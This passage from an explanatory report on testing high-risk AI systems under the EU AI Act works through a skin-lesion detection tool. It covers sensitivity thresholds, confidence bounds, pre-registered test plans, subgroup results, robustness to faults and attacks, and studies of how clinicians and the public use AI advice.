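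Most providers need at least two metrics, and combining them into one score can hide what matters. A common combination is the *F-score*, calculated from precision *P* and recall *R* (another name for sensitivity):

F = (1 + *β*²) × *P* × *R* ÷ (*β*² × *P* + *R*)

With *β* = 1, a tool with 50% precision and 90% sensitivity scores 0.64, and so does a tool with 90% precision and 50% sensitivity, which misses half of all melanomas. Setting *β* = 2 gives sensitivity more weight, so the tools score 0.78 and 0.55. However, *β* has a non-linear effect, so a developer can't easily choose a value that reflects their view about patients, and an auditor can't easily infer that view from the value. A weighted sum is easier to interpret, and separate figures are clearer still. With separate figures, the provider makes the judgement when it sets the thresholds. A provider that requires 90% sensitivity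 but only 80% specificity has also treated misses as worse than false alarms.

How the provider measures performance determines which groups' results the test will estimate well. Stratified sampling can give a test set the right shares of women and of each ethnic group, but few data sets are large enough to do this for every combination of sex and ethnicity. A test set with the right share of women and the right share of black patients may still contain hardly any black women. *Bootstrapping*, the most common way to estimate uncertainty in machine learning, draws many new test sets at random from the existing one and records how much the score varies. It can't make up for patients missing from the original set, because it never draws new ones.

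How much error the threshold should allow depends on what the system will replace. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while everyone else relies on a GP to notice a suspicious lesion. A tool that took over the yearly check-ups would have to outperform dermatologists. A tool that only supplemented GP visits could be useful with a lower score, so a model that failed as a replacement for dermatologists might still pass as a supplement to GPs.

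### Where the required figure can come from

The most obvious baseline is how well people do the job now. Schnurr treats average human accuracy as a lower bound for "appropriate" accuracy under the AI Act. If a conventional technical system in common use is more accurate than people, its accuracy is the lower bound instead. AI brings extra risks, such as opaque reasoning, so it should at least match what it replaces, and arguably do better to make up for those risks. Schnurr considers this higher standard but finds it hard to apply, because such different risks and benefits don't simply cancel out.

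This comparison is weaker if nobody knows how well the present procedure works. Doctors seldom biopsy the moles that GPs dismiss, so GPs' sensitivity is hard to measure. Even a carefully counted benchmark, such as road deaths, can change over time. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, calls the human driver a "moving target", since US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. When the benchmark is an estimate, the test has to allow for error in both the benchmark and the system's score, which takes more data. A slightly lower score than the present one may also be acceptable, for example if a tool sorts patients so that the most urgent are seen sooner. A *non-inferiority* test suits that case, because it checks that the system is no worse than the benchmark by more than a margin set in advance.

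Comparing a system with people also requires choosing which people to compare it with. Waymo, a US driverless taxi company, compares its crash rates with those of all human drivers in the same areas, including drunk and distracted ones, to measure its effect on present road safety. When it assesses collision avoidance, it also uses a stricter benchmark, an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. It can't easily calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

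A tool that only has to match the average doctor can pass while being worse than most competent doctors, if a few poor ones lower the average. Requiring it to match experts can keep a useful tool out of places that have no experts. People and models also fail on different cases, so a tool as sensitive as GPs overall could still harm patients if it missed obvious melanomas and GPs trusted it.

A provider can instead start from a tolerable rate of harm and work backwards. At 2% prevalence, 10,000 photographs include 200 melanomas. If the tool may leave at most 20 of them unflagged, its sensitivity must be at least 90%. This approach ties the threshold directly to patients and works even for a new task with no existing procedure to compare. (For new tasks, Schnurr suggests requiring enough accuracy to avoid causing risks to users, which no diagnostic tool could meet if taken literally.)

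One objection to setting a limit before the test is that somebody has to choose it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of work on automated driving, notes that acceptable risk depends on public consensus, that no agreed safety benchmark exists, and that experts doubt a single number could capture safety. Waymo (2025) applies twelve acceptance criteria before a deployment, which *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) presents as a way to judge the risk that remains in each new deployment. Twelve criteria can cover more of safety than a single number, but Waymo still chooses them and decides whether it has met them.

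The remaining option is to require that a system perform as well as the best one available. Schnurr would count other AI systems as the state of the art only once they have performed at that level for a reasonable period. Otherwise a single exceptional product could suddenly make all its rivals inappropriate, wasting deployers' investments and giving competitors no time to catch up. This is a fair point about markets, but the delay would harm patients whose melanomas the weaker tools miss. Schnurr's paper, written for the think tank CERRE, had support or input from companies including Amazon and Microsoft, though they are not responsible for its contents. Two products' published scores are also hard to compare unless someone has run both on the same cases.

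A sensible provider would combine these approaches. It could treat the present procedure's performance as a minimum, calculate a second threshold from tolerable harm, and adopt the stricter of the two. Suppose GPs working alone refer 85% of the melanomas they see, and a panel of clinicians and patients accepts at most 20 misses per 10,000 photographs. If 200 of those photographs show melanomas, the required sensitivity is 90%. The provider should also record the panel's reasoning so that an authority or a GP practice can dispute it.

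### From an observed score to a lower bound

In the previous section, reweighting gave an expected sensitivity of 89% for the lesion tool in general practice. Suppose the provider retrains the tool on more phone photographs and wants to show that the new version reaches 90%. The provider collects fresh cases from general practices, with the mix of cameras used there.

To allow for chance, the provider interprets "probabilistic threshold" in the statistical sense and requires the lower confidence bound on sensitivity, not just the observed sensitivity, to reach 90%. At one-sided 95% confidence, this bound would exceed the true sensitivity in only about 5% of repeated tests. The interval is one-sided because the provider only needs to rule out a sensitivity that is too low.

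The simple formula for an interval works badly near 100%, so the provider uses the *Wilson interval*. For an observed sensitivity *s* in *n* melanomas, with *z* = 1.645, its lower bound is

*L* = [*s* + *z*²/2*n* − *z* × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Consider two alternative designs for the test:

- With 100 melanomas, of which the tool finds 93, *L* = (0.930 + 0.0135 − 0.0441) ÷ 1.027 = 87.6%, and the tool does not pass.
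- With 300 melanomas, of which it finds 279, *L* = (0.930 + 0.0045 − 0.0246) ÷ 1.009 = 90.2%, and it passes.

The observed sensitivity is 93% in both tests. The tool fails the smaller one because 100 melanomas are too few to rule out a sensitivity below 90%, which doesn't show that its sensitivity is actually that low.

A provider should therefore work out beforehand how likely a good tool is to pass. Kalra and Paddock point out that testers can mistakenly approve a system that is no better than the benchmark or fail one that is better. The second mistake also causes deaths if it delays a useful product. The table gives the approximate chances of passing for two tools that deserve to pass.

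| Melanomas in the test | Fewest the tool must find | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 93% | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 95% | Lesions needed at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 29% | 62% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 279 | 56% | 95% | 15,000 |
| 600 | 553 | 81% | over 99% | 30,000 |

A tool whose true sensitivity is 93% has little more than an even chance of passing, even in the test with 300 melanomas. The provider can raise that chance by enlarging the test or improving the tool, and increasing sensitivity by two percentage points helps more than doubling the number of melanomas.

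The last column shows why testers enrich their samples. Photographing 15,000 lesions to obtain 300 melanomas would take years in a handful of practices, and the other 14,700 lesions would measure specificity far more precisely than necessary. By the same method, 1,000 harmless lesions are enough to show a specificity of 80% if the tool leaves at least 821 unflagged. The provider could therefore test only 1,300 lesions, as long as the extra melanomas resemble those that GPs see.

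Similarity between cases from the same practice also affects the bound. With the earlier correlation of 0.05, 300 melanomas, ten from each of 30 practices, would provide about as much information as 207 independent ones. The bound for an observed 93% would then be 89.5%, and the tool would fail.

### Why the plan has to come first

The provider has to choose one of the two designs before it starts. Suppose it tests 100 melanomas, sees the tool fail, and then adds 200 more to try again. A tool with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% would have two chances to pass by luck, which would raise its chance of passing from about 5% to roughly 9%. More looks at the data would raise it further. A provider that wants to check the results early can plan for this by using a stricter standard at each look. With 97.5% confidence at both looks, the tool would have to find 96 of the first 100 melanomas or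 281 of all 300, and its total chance of passing by luck would stay at about 5%.

Testing many versions also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If a company tests ten versions that all have a true sensitivity of 90%, each on its own fresh cases and with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. The company could then present only the report for a version that passed, which would look sound on its own.

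Tuning on the test set does more damage. A developer who has the 300 labelled melanomas can lower the cut-off until the tool flags 279 of them. This works with any model, even a useless one, so the resulting bound would be no evidence about new patients. Well-meaning engineers can also spoil a test by studying the missed melanomas, adding similar pictures to the training data and rerunning the test. The new score partly measures how well they fixed those particular misses. Schnurr suggests that standards could require separate test sets. A provider can also give the test labels to someone outside the development team, who releases only the final result.

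Thresholds are just as easy to change after the test. A company whose tool scores 88% against a planned threshold of 90% may learn that GPs score only 85% and decide that this was the right comparison all along. The lower threshold might be reasonable. But if the company would never have considered it after a score of 92%, it chose the threshold to fit the result.

A dated plan guards against all this. It should state:

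- the version of the system and its cut-off
- the metrics, thresholds and confidence level
- the number of cases and the groups that testers will measure separately
- the treatment of unusable photographs and missing diagnoses
- the statistical method
- what happens if the system fails

The method used to calculate the lower bound can decide a borderline result. A tool that finds 25 of 25 melanomas has a lower bound of 90.2% by Wilson's method but 88.7% by the more cautious exact method, so it would meet a 90% threshold only under Wilson's method.

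Waymo describes a similar routine for its crash statistics. It publishes its benchmarks and methods in advance and evaluates an outcome only once it has enough miles, according to an earlier calculation, to detect a difference. If the lesion tool fails its test, a reasonable rule would be to test a changed version on new cases and keep the report of the failure alongside the new one.

### What a small subgroup can show

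An overall pass may be weak evidence of how well the tool works for a particular group. Suppose 20 of the 300 melanomas are on dark skin and the tool finds 17 of them, or 85%. The provider may report that result and state, with 95% confidence, that the tool's sensitivity for these patients is at least about 68%. The provider may not claim 90% sensitivity for them or say that the tool works equally well on all skin tones.

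These results also don't show that the tool works worse on dark skin. The corresponding upper bound is about 94%, so chance could explain the whole difference. Drawing conclusions from a small group is risky. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a report on a study by a US road safety institute, says that Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers overall but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was relatively small. Waymo's own figures up to June 2026, based on 21 million miles in Austin, show 84% fewer injury crashes there than the human benchmark. The two comparisons count different kinds of crash, but the early Austin figure would have been a poor basis for a conclusion.

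With only 20 cases, the tool could not have reached 90% for dark skin, because even finding all 20 would have given a lower bound of 88%. A provider that wants to make this claim has to plan for more cases from the start. It may set a lower threshold for a small group if it can justify one. For example, 60 melanomas would be enough to show a sensitivity of 80% if the tool found 54 of them. But a lower threshold for dark-skinned patients would mean accepting more missed cancers among them, which is hard to defend if the only reason is that their photographs were harder to collect.

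Requiring every group to pass is the fairest rule, but it makes the system less likely to pass overall. If each of three groups independently has an 81% chance of passing, the chance that all three pass is 53%. Providers may be tempted to test many groups and advertise only the ones that passed. Naming the groups in the test plan and reporting the results for all of them prevents this.

### Rare harms and the zero-failure rule

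Some harms are so rare that a test may not contain a single one. An example would be the lesion tool writing its answer into the wrong patient's record. Let *F* be the highest acceptable rate of such failures. If the true rate were *F*, the chance of *n* uses without any failure would be (1 − *F*)ⁿ. The provider wants a clean run to be strong evidence that the rate is lower, so it requires this chance to be at most 5%:

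(1 − *F*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 ÷ *F*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *F*, ln(1 − *F*) is about −*F*. To show that mix-ups occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses, the provider needs about 30,000 uses without one. With 15,000 uses and no mix-ups, it could show only that the rate is below 1 in 5,000. If the plan allowed one mix-up, the test would need about 47,000 uses.

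Kalra and Paddock applied this rule to automated driving. Human drivers in the US caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *F* is 0.0000000109 per mile. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

The required mileage depends heavily on the confidence level. It rises to about 422 million miles at 99% and falls to about 64 million at 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components. At 95%, allowing for one death raises it to about 435 million. Meeting any of these requirements would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. If automated cars were 20% safer, a company would need 11 billion miles, or some 500 years with the same fleet, for an 80% chance of demonstrating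 an improvement. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same comparison for reported injuries would take 161 million miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's calculation and similar ones for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are very few crashes. This criticism hardly affects Kalra and Paddock's main results. They derived the figure of 275 million miles without a normal distribution, and 11 billion miles of driving would include nearly 100 deaths, enough for the approximation to work well.

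The stronger objection is that the calculation assumes the system and its patterns of use don't change. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, making this point. Developers update driving software often, and strictly speaking, each update restarts the count. Waymo combines miles from successive releases, partly because dividing them would leave too few for a useful comparison. By June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and it still considered this too few to test fatalities separately.

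A company preparing its first release has far fewer miles than that. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish safety before release, and recommend adding simulation, accelerated testing, scenario tests and pilot studies. Similarly, instead of waiting for 30,000 ordinary uses of the lesion tool, engineers can try to cause record mix-ups by entering patients with the same name or dropping the connection halfway through. The provider can keep counting mix-ups after release.

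## Testing with faults, poor inputs and attacks

*Robustness testing*, such as trying to cause record mix-ups, checks whether a system still behaves acceptably when something goes wrong. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to cope with faults, errors and deliberate attacks, but does not specify how much they must withstand.

A claim that a system is "robust" means little without details. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) separates "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that must stay stable, from "robustness to what", the disturbance it must withstand. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), based on a review of 74 studies and a survey of 128 practitioners, says a claim also needs an acceptance criterion. For the lesion tool, a testable claim would be that sensitivity stays at or above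 90% on photographs with up to a stated amount of blur. Evidence for that claim would not show that the tool also works on photographs taken in dim light.

### Choosing the faults

The provider can start from its list of conditions of use and ask what could go wrong at each point between the patient and the GP's screen. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts image faults by whether they arise in the surroundings, the camera, the processing software or the transfer of the picture. The cause matters because faults that look alike can affect a model differently. For example, a moving hand, poor focus and smoothing software all produce blur, but a model that copes with one kind may fail on another.

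For the lesion tool, the list might begin like this:

| Source | Fault to test | Acceptable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Dim room, or hair over the lesion | Correct answer, or a request for a new picture |
| Camera | Dirty lens or poor focus | Correct answer, or a request for a new picture |
| Transfer | Connection drops halfway through | An alert, and no partial result in the record |
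| Patient record | Age missing, or body site contradicts the picture | A request for staff to check the record |
| Connected systems | Hospital's referral system is down | A warning that the referral has not gone out |

Testers can imitate the first two by altering stored pictures, but testing the other three requires the whole system. Missing data can be especially dangerous because software may replace an empty field with a default value, such as an age of zero for a patient whose age is unknown. Testers can delete each input in turn, then replace it with a contradictory one, and count how often the system answers without a warning.

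For connected equipment, *chaos engineering* means deliberately causing failures in an environment that resembles the live one. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists it among the ways to check resilience under Article 15. Researchers can easily overlook external components. Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from the literature, and added one on external models, data and services only after two practitioners raised it. This requirement also calls for auditors to state how limited access to such components restricts their conclusions. A provider that can't inspect a cloud service it buys can still block access to it during a test and see what the tool does.

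No standard yet lists the faults to test for in a product like this. Tamponi and colleagues note that by 2025 the EU had adopted only one international document on robustness, which gives just an overview of methods. They want field-specific standards that identify the relevant risks. Until those exist, the provider has to justify its own list.

### Raising the severity in stages

The next step is to make each fault gradually worse until performance falls below the acceptance threshold. Suppose the provider blurs photographs of 300 melanomas by increasing amounts. As before, the lower confidence bound on sensitivity must reach 90%. All figures for the tool in this section are invented.

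| Blur level | Melanomas found | Sensitivity | Lower bound | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none added) | 285 | 95% | 92.5% | Yes |
| 1 | 281 | 94% | 90.9% | Yes |
| 2 | 270 | 90% | 86.8% | No |
| 3 | 240 | 80% | 75.9% | No |

The limit lies between levels 1 and 2, and the provider can add intermediate levels to locate it more precisely. The provider should then confirm the limit on new pictures, because choosing it from these 300 is a form of tuning on the test set. It should also compare the limit with real use. If 6% of the photographs in the pilot were blurrier than level 1, the tool needs a safe way to handle such photographs.

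Another tester can't judge how strong a fault was from its level number alone. Becker and colleagues compare two software tools that both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, and the same level produces different amounts of blur in each. The steps between levels can also be uneven within one tool. Becker and colleagues therefore measure how much each altered picture differs from the original, and a provider can report such a measurement alongside the level.

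The levels should also cover what happens in practice. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test of models that count people in crowds, kept its artificial rain and snow between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real weather on selected measures of appearance. This keeps the test realistic but leaves out the most extreme weather, which a provider looking for dangerous failures should also include.

Performance doesn't always fall steadily as conditions get worse. In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) tested systems that work out a camera's path from its video. Under artificial rain, one system's average error was 112 metres at the mildest level and 88 metres at the heaviest. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that the ranking of image models can also change with severity, so the model with the best average over all levels may not be the best under the conditions a deployer faces.

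### Whether artificial faults predict real ones

The blur limit above applies to blur made by software. Image recognition researchers have long asked whether tests with such blur help predict performance on real images, such as a nurse's shaky photograph. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which applied noise, blur, simulated weather and compression, each at five strengths, to a standard set of test photographs. It became the usual test of robustness because it took few resources to run and was repeatable.

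Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cast doubt on it with a study of 204 models. Models that are more accurate on ordinary pictures also tend to do better on changed ones, so the researchers corrected for this:

effective robustness = accuracy on changed data − *β*(accuracy on ordinary data)

Here *β* gives the accuracy on changed data expected of a standard model with the same accuracy on unchanged data. Effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on a newly collected set of natural photographs, so a model could handle artificial noise unusually well and gain almost nothing on real pictures. A year later, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reported that selected sets of corruptions predicted natural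 robustness better than the standard sets.

More recent results are mixed. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every part of a street scene. Average performance on artificial corruptions correlated at 0.76 with performance in real bad weather and at night. But they compared raw scores without Taori's correction, so some of this correlation may reflect that good models do well on most tests. The correlation also varied by condition, from 0.87 for snow to 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night. The artificial snow had the high correlation even though it didn't look much like real snow, so a realistic appearance is a poor guide to whether a test works.

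Thomas and colleagues found that artificial faults can favour the wrong product. Simple image effects favoured one camera-tracking system over another in 30 of 43 comparisons, but effects that accounted for the scene's depth favoured the other in all 33. Combinations of effects favoured the same system as real drives in rain and winter, but the wrong one for a real evening drive. One real drive per condition is weak evidence for a general rule, but the results are a good reason to check whether artificial faults favour the same system as real conditions.

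The most useful evidence for a provider comes from *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026). Wei, Zhang and colleagues started with pictures that 44 models had classified, corrupted them with software, and compared the results with those for photographs of the same pictures on screens and in print. When they ranked the pictures by how poorly each model handled the software corruptions, the riskiest 20% included 67% of the failures on mild screen photographs and 45% on mild print photographs. When they ranked by the model's confidence on the original picture instead, the figures were 58% and 36%. On the most difficult print photographs, the results from software corruptions were hardly better than chance at separating failures from successes.

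Results on artificial changes also helped predict a model's overall accuracy under mild real changes. Adding them reduced the average prediction error from 4.9 to 2.7 percentage points for screens and from 6.6 to 3.0 for prints. Predictions with an error of three points can help people choose between models, but they can't establish that a tool with a predicted sensitivity of 91% meets a 90% threshold.

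Modern models have also often been trained on the kinds of corruption used to test them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that huge collections of web pictures already contain blur, noise and compression, so a high ImageNet-C score no longer shows that a model can handle unfamiliar corruptions. The provider of the lesion tool may not mind, since it wants a tool that has learned to cope with blur. But it can't treat success on blur as evidence of how the tool will handle a fault that was missing from both training and testing.

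Artificial faults are therefore most useful as an easy way to find weaknesses. Once the provider knows roughly where the tool begins to fail, nurses can photograph real lesions out of focus and in dim rooms, and the provider can use those pictures to establish the tool's limit.

### Testing the fallback

When conditions exceed what a system can handle, it should refuse to answer, raise an alert or hand the case over to a person. A plausible wrong answer is harder to protect against than a missing one. In a vehicle, for example, a wrong answer may go straight to the steering software, whereas a missing answer can trigger a backup. In tests by Thomas and colleagues, the older tracking system gave no usable path in 26 of 63 attempts with simple image effects. Two newer systems always gave a path, but under the more complex effects that path was often over 100 metres off.

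The lesion tool's fallback might be a check that refuses poor photographs. Testers should count both how often it accepts a picture the model can't handle and how often it refuses one the model can. Such checks are hard to build. *Enhanced Dermatology Image Quality Assessment via Cross-Domain Training* (2025) describes two earlier ones with mixed results, although one performed about as well as the dermatologists it was compared with. The share of pictures refused depends on the cut-off, as *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) shows for blurred dermatoscope images.

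Suppose a variant of the tool receives photographs of 300 melanomas. It refuses 30 and flags 258 of the other 270.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When the tool accepts a picture of a melanoma, how often does it flag it? | 258 of 270 | 95.6% |
| How many of all the melanomas does the tool flag? | 258 of 300 | 86% |
| How many melanomas receive no answer? | 30 of 300 | 10% |
| How many patients with melanoma are referred if staff refer every refused case as well as every flagged one? | 288 of 300 | 96% |

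A GP can use the 95.6% figure to judge how far to trust the tool once it has accepted a picture. A practice deciding whether to buy the tool needs the 86% figure, because its patients include those whose pictures the tool refuses. If the required sensitivity were 90%, the tool would pass on accepted pictures, where the lower bound is 93%, but fail when all melanomas are counted, where the lower bound is 82%. The test plan therefore has to specify which group the threshold applies to.

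Reporting only the first figure would also reward a tool for refusing difficult cases. If it refused the 150 hardest pictures and flagged 149 of the rest, its sensitivity on accepted pictures would be over 99%, but it would have flagged fewer than half of all melanomas.

The 96% depends on what staff do after a refusal. At 2% prevalence, if the tool refuses 10% of all pictures, 10,000 photographs produce 1,000 refusals, of which only 20 show melanomas. Referring everyone would send 980 people without melanoma to a dermatologist. Taking another picture is less work than a referral if the patient is still in the room. *DermAI* (Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone app that checks picture quality on the device during the consultation, so staff can retake a poor picture before the patient leaves. In the worst case, a busy GP treats "no answer" as "nothing found". The tool has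 then contributed nothing for those 30 patients and may have falsely reassured their doctor.

Testers should count the pictures a tool rejects separately for each camera and skin tone. A tool that rejects most phone pictures of dark skin could have excellent sensitivity on the few it accepts and still be useless to many patients. If a tool sends alerts, testers should also check whether they reach the right person in time, including when the usual network has failed.

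### Systems that keep learning

An ordinary test can't reveal a feedback loop because it measures only one version of the system, and a loop develops over several rounds of learning. The lesion tool, for example, might get steadily worse at recognising the kinds of melanoma it misses, because it would seldom learn from them.

The provider can simulate this before release using cases whose diagnoses it already knows. It trains one copy of the tool on all the diagnoses and a second copy only on those doctors would have learned in practice, mainly for lesions the tool flagged. After each round of training, testers score both copies on a fixed set of cases that neither was trained on. Suppose both start at 92% sensitivity, and after five rounds the first is at 93% and the second is at 85%. The missing diagnoses are then the likely cause of the gap.

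The provider can then repeat the rehearsal with a countermeasure, such as having specialists examine a random sample of unflagged lesions. The provider should also check that the system blocks an update that fails the acceptance threshold and can return to the previous version. The rehearsal depends on assumptions about which lesions doctors would biopsy, so the provider should try several.

### Deliberate attacks

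Unlike accidental faults, attacks target a system's weak points. A tool that is right on 99% of blurred pictures may still be easy to fool if an attacker can reliably find the other 1%. Resistance to attack also doesn't show that a model can cope with ordinary change. In Taori and colleagues' study, the correlation between effective robustness to attacks and effective robustness on natural photographs was −0.05. The provider therefore needs to test attacks separately from accidental faults and ordinary change.

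CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the draft cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI, has clauses on testing for each main type of attack in Article 15(5). For the lesion tool, the tests would have to answer questions such as these:

| Type of attack | What the provider needs to find out |
|---|---|
| Tampering with training data | Could altered pictures or labels enter unnoticed, and how much harm would they do? |
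| Tampering with a pre-trained model | Does a component from another company contain hidden behaviour? |
| Misleading inputs | Can small deliberate changes to a picture reverse the answer? |
| Attacks on confidentiality | Can outsiders obtain patients' data or copy the model? |

The draft also covers attacks that exploit a model's flaws, and tests that combine several kinds of attack. It does not cover ordinary IT security, so the provider has to test the practice's login system and network connections under other standards.

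Before testing, the provider should write down what it assumes an attacker knows and can do, which Owotogbe and colleagues call a *threat model*. Someone who can only submit pictures poses a different threat from an employee with a copy of the model. Some attacks are more plausible than others. Tamponi and colleagues note that attacks are a crucial concern for self-driving cars but not necessarily for an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. A provider that leaves out a type of attack should record why.

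A security test can't support the kind of statistical claim made for ordinary cases. If testers attack a system 3,000 times without success, they can't use the zero-failure rule to conclude that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, because their attempts are not a random sample of future attacks. The result shows only that these testers did not succeed with the knowledge and time they had. The test report should therefore state who the testers were, what access they had, how long they spent and which version they attacked.

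The Act calls for measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks as well as prevent them, so testers should also check whether anyone notices a successful attack and how long it takes to restore a safe version. The draft standard has clauses on acceptance criteria for these tests, on life-cycle events that trigger testing, and on documentation. It acknowledges that no provider can remove every risk, and it allows alternative measures if the provider justifies them in its technical documentation. Providers should also record details of remaining weaknesses there, where authorities can read them. The instructions for use should tell practices how to protect the tool without revealing how to attack it.

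## Testing with the people who will use the system

A tool that performs well in tests, even on blurred images and under attack, can still fail once people use it. Staff may photograph the wrong mole, distrust a correct flag, follow a false alarm, or assume a mole is harmless because the tool didn't flag it. They may also work around the tool, for example by retaking a picture until the flag disappears. To find these problems, testers have to give the tool to people like its future users and measure what they decide.

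### A randomised study of chatbots for medical decisions

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested large language models with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that might arise at home, such as a student's sudden severe headache. For each, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed conditions that could explain the symptoms.

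The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and they mostly relied on internet search or their own knowledge. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

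| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but they did worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming them correctly were 1.76 times as high.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 95% when they worked alone. The larger loss came afterwards, when many users left that condition out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users listed, 39% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

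The researchers also read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user supplied more later in only 7 of those. Doctors learn to ask for what patients leave out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 patients. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

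Scores on exam questions would not have predicted these results. On 236 questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored over 80% where fewer than 20% of their users succeeded.

The study has limits. Participants acted out a written case for £2.25, and people with real symptoms might take more care or panic. The scenarios covered common conditions. The researchers registered the human experiment in advance but added the tests of models alone afterwards, so the most striking comparison was not planned from the start.

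The models are also old. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with 2026 models. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six newer models on 60 cases, but without users. The models recommended an acceptable level of urgency about 80% of the time. On four clear emergencies, however, 17% to 50% of their answers were not urgent enough, depending on the question format. Newer models may know more medicine, but their answers may still depend heavily on how a frightened person describes the problem.

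A better interface may help. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots built on the same model, using 866 conversations with 802 US adults. One led users through a structured preparation for a doctor's appointment, and the other had minimal instructions. Clinicians and users both rated the structured one higher, but their ratings did not correlate significantly, so a provider can't substitute user satisfaction for expert review. The study also measured the quality of the conversations rather than the decisions people made afterwards.

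### A field study of eye screening in Thailand

Problems can also arise with systems that do not involve conversation. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines a Google system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses sent photographs to a specialist and could wait up to ten weeks for an answer. Google's system was over 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle answer within ten minutes.

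The researchers visited 11 clinics regularly over eight months to interview nurses and watch them screen patients. Another team measured the system's accuracy at the same time. Nurses often worked quickly and in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their pictures for falling below a set quality. Patients whose pictures it rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Nurses resented this when they saw no sign of disease, and sometimes wasted time retaking or editing the picture.

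Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each picture took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in two hours. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral could require so much time and travel.

The system also had benefits. Nurses could act on a positive result immediately, and some hoped it would back up their own readings when doctors dismissed them. The team fixed one problem during the study by having eye specialists review refused pictures alongside the patient's records, so the clinic no longer referred all of these patients automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

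The model could still have been accurate. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested Google's system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. It found 91% of sight-threatening cases, against 85% for the specialists who checked its work, and the two had almost the same specificity. If a provider had published only these figures, clinics would not have learned about the queue or the wasted journeys.

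Beede and colleagues had no comparison group, so their study can't establish whether patients were better off than under the old procedure. The rejection rate is also hard to apply elsewhere. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts it between 8% and 39% in the Thai screening study. A model built today might accept darker pictures, but slow internet connections at clinics would still be a problem.

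### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A person can follow wrong advice (*over-reliance*) or reject correct advice (*under-reliance*), and an average score can hide both. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues measured the two separately with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 written questions, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and could then change their own answer.

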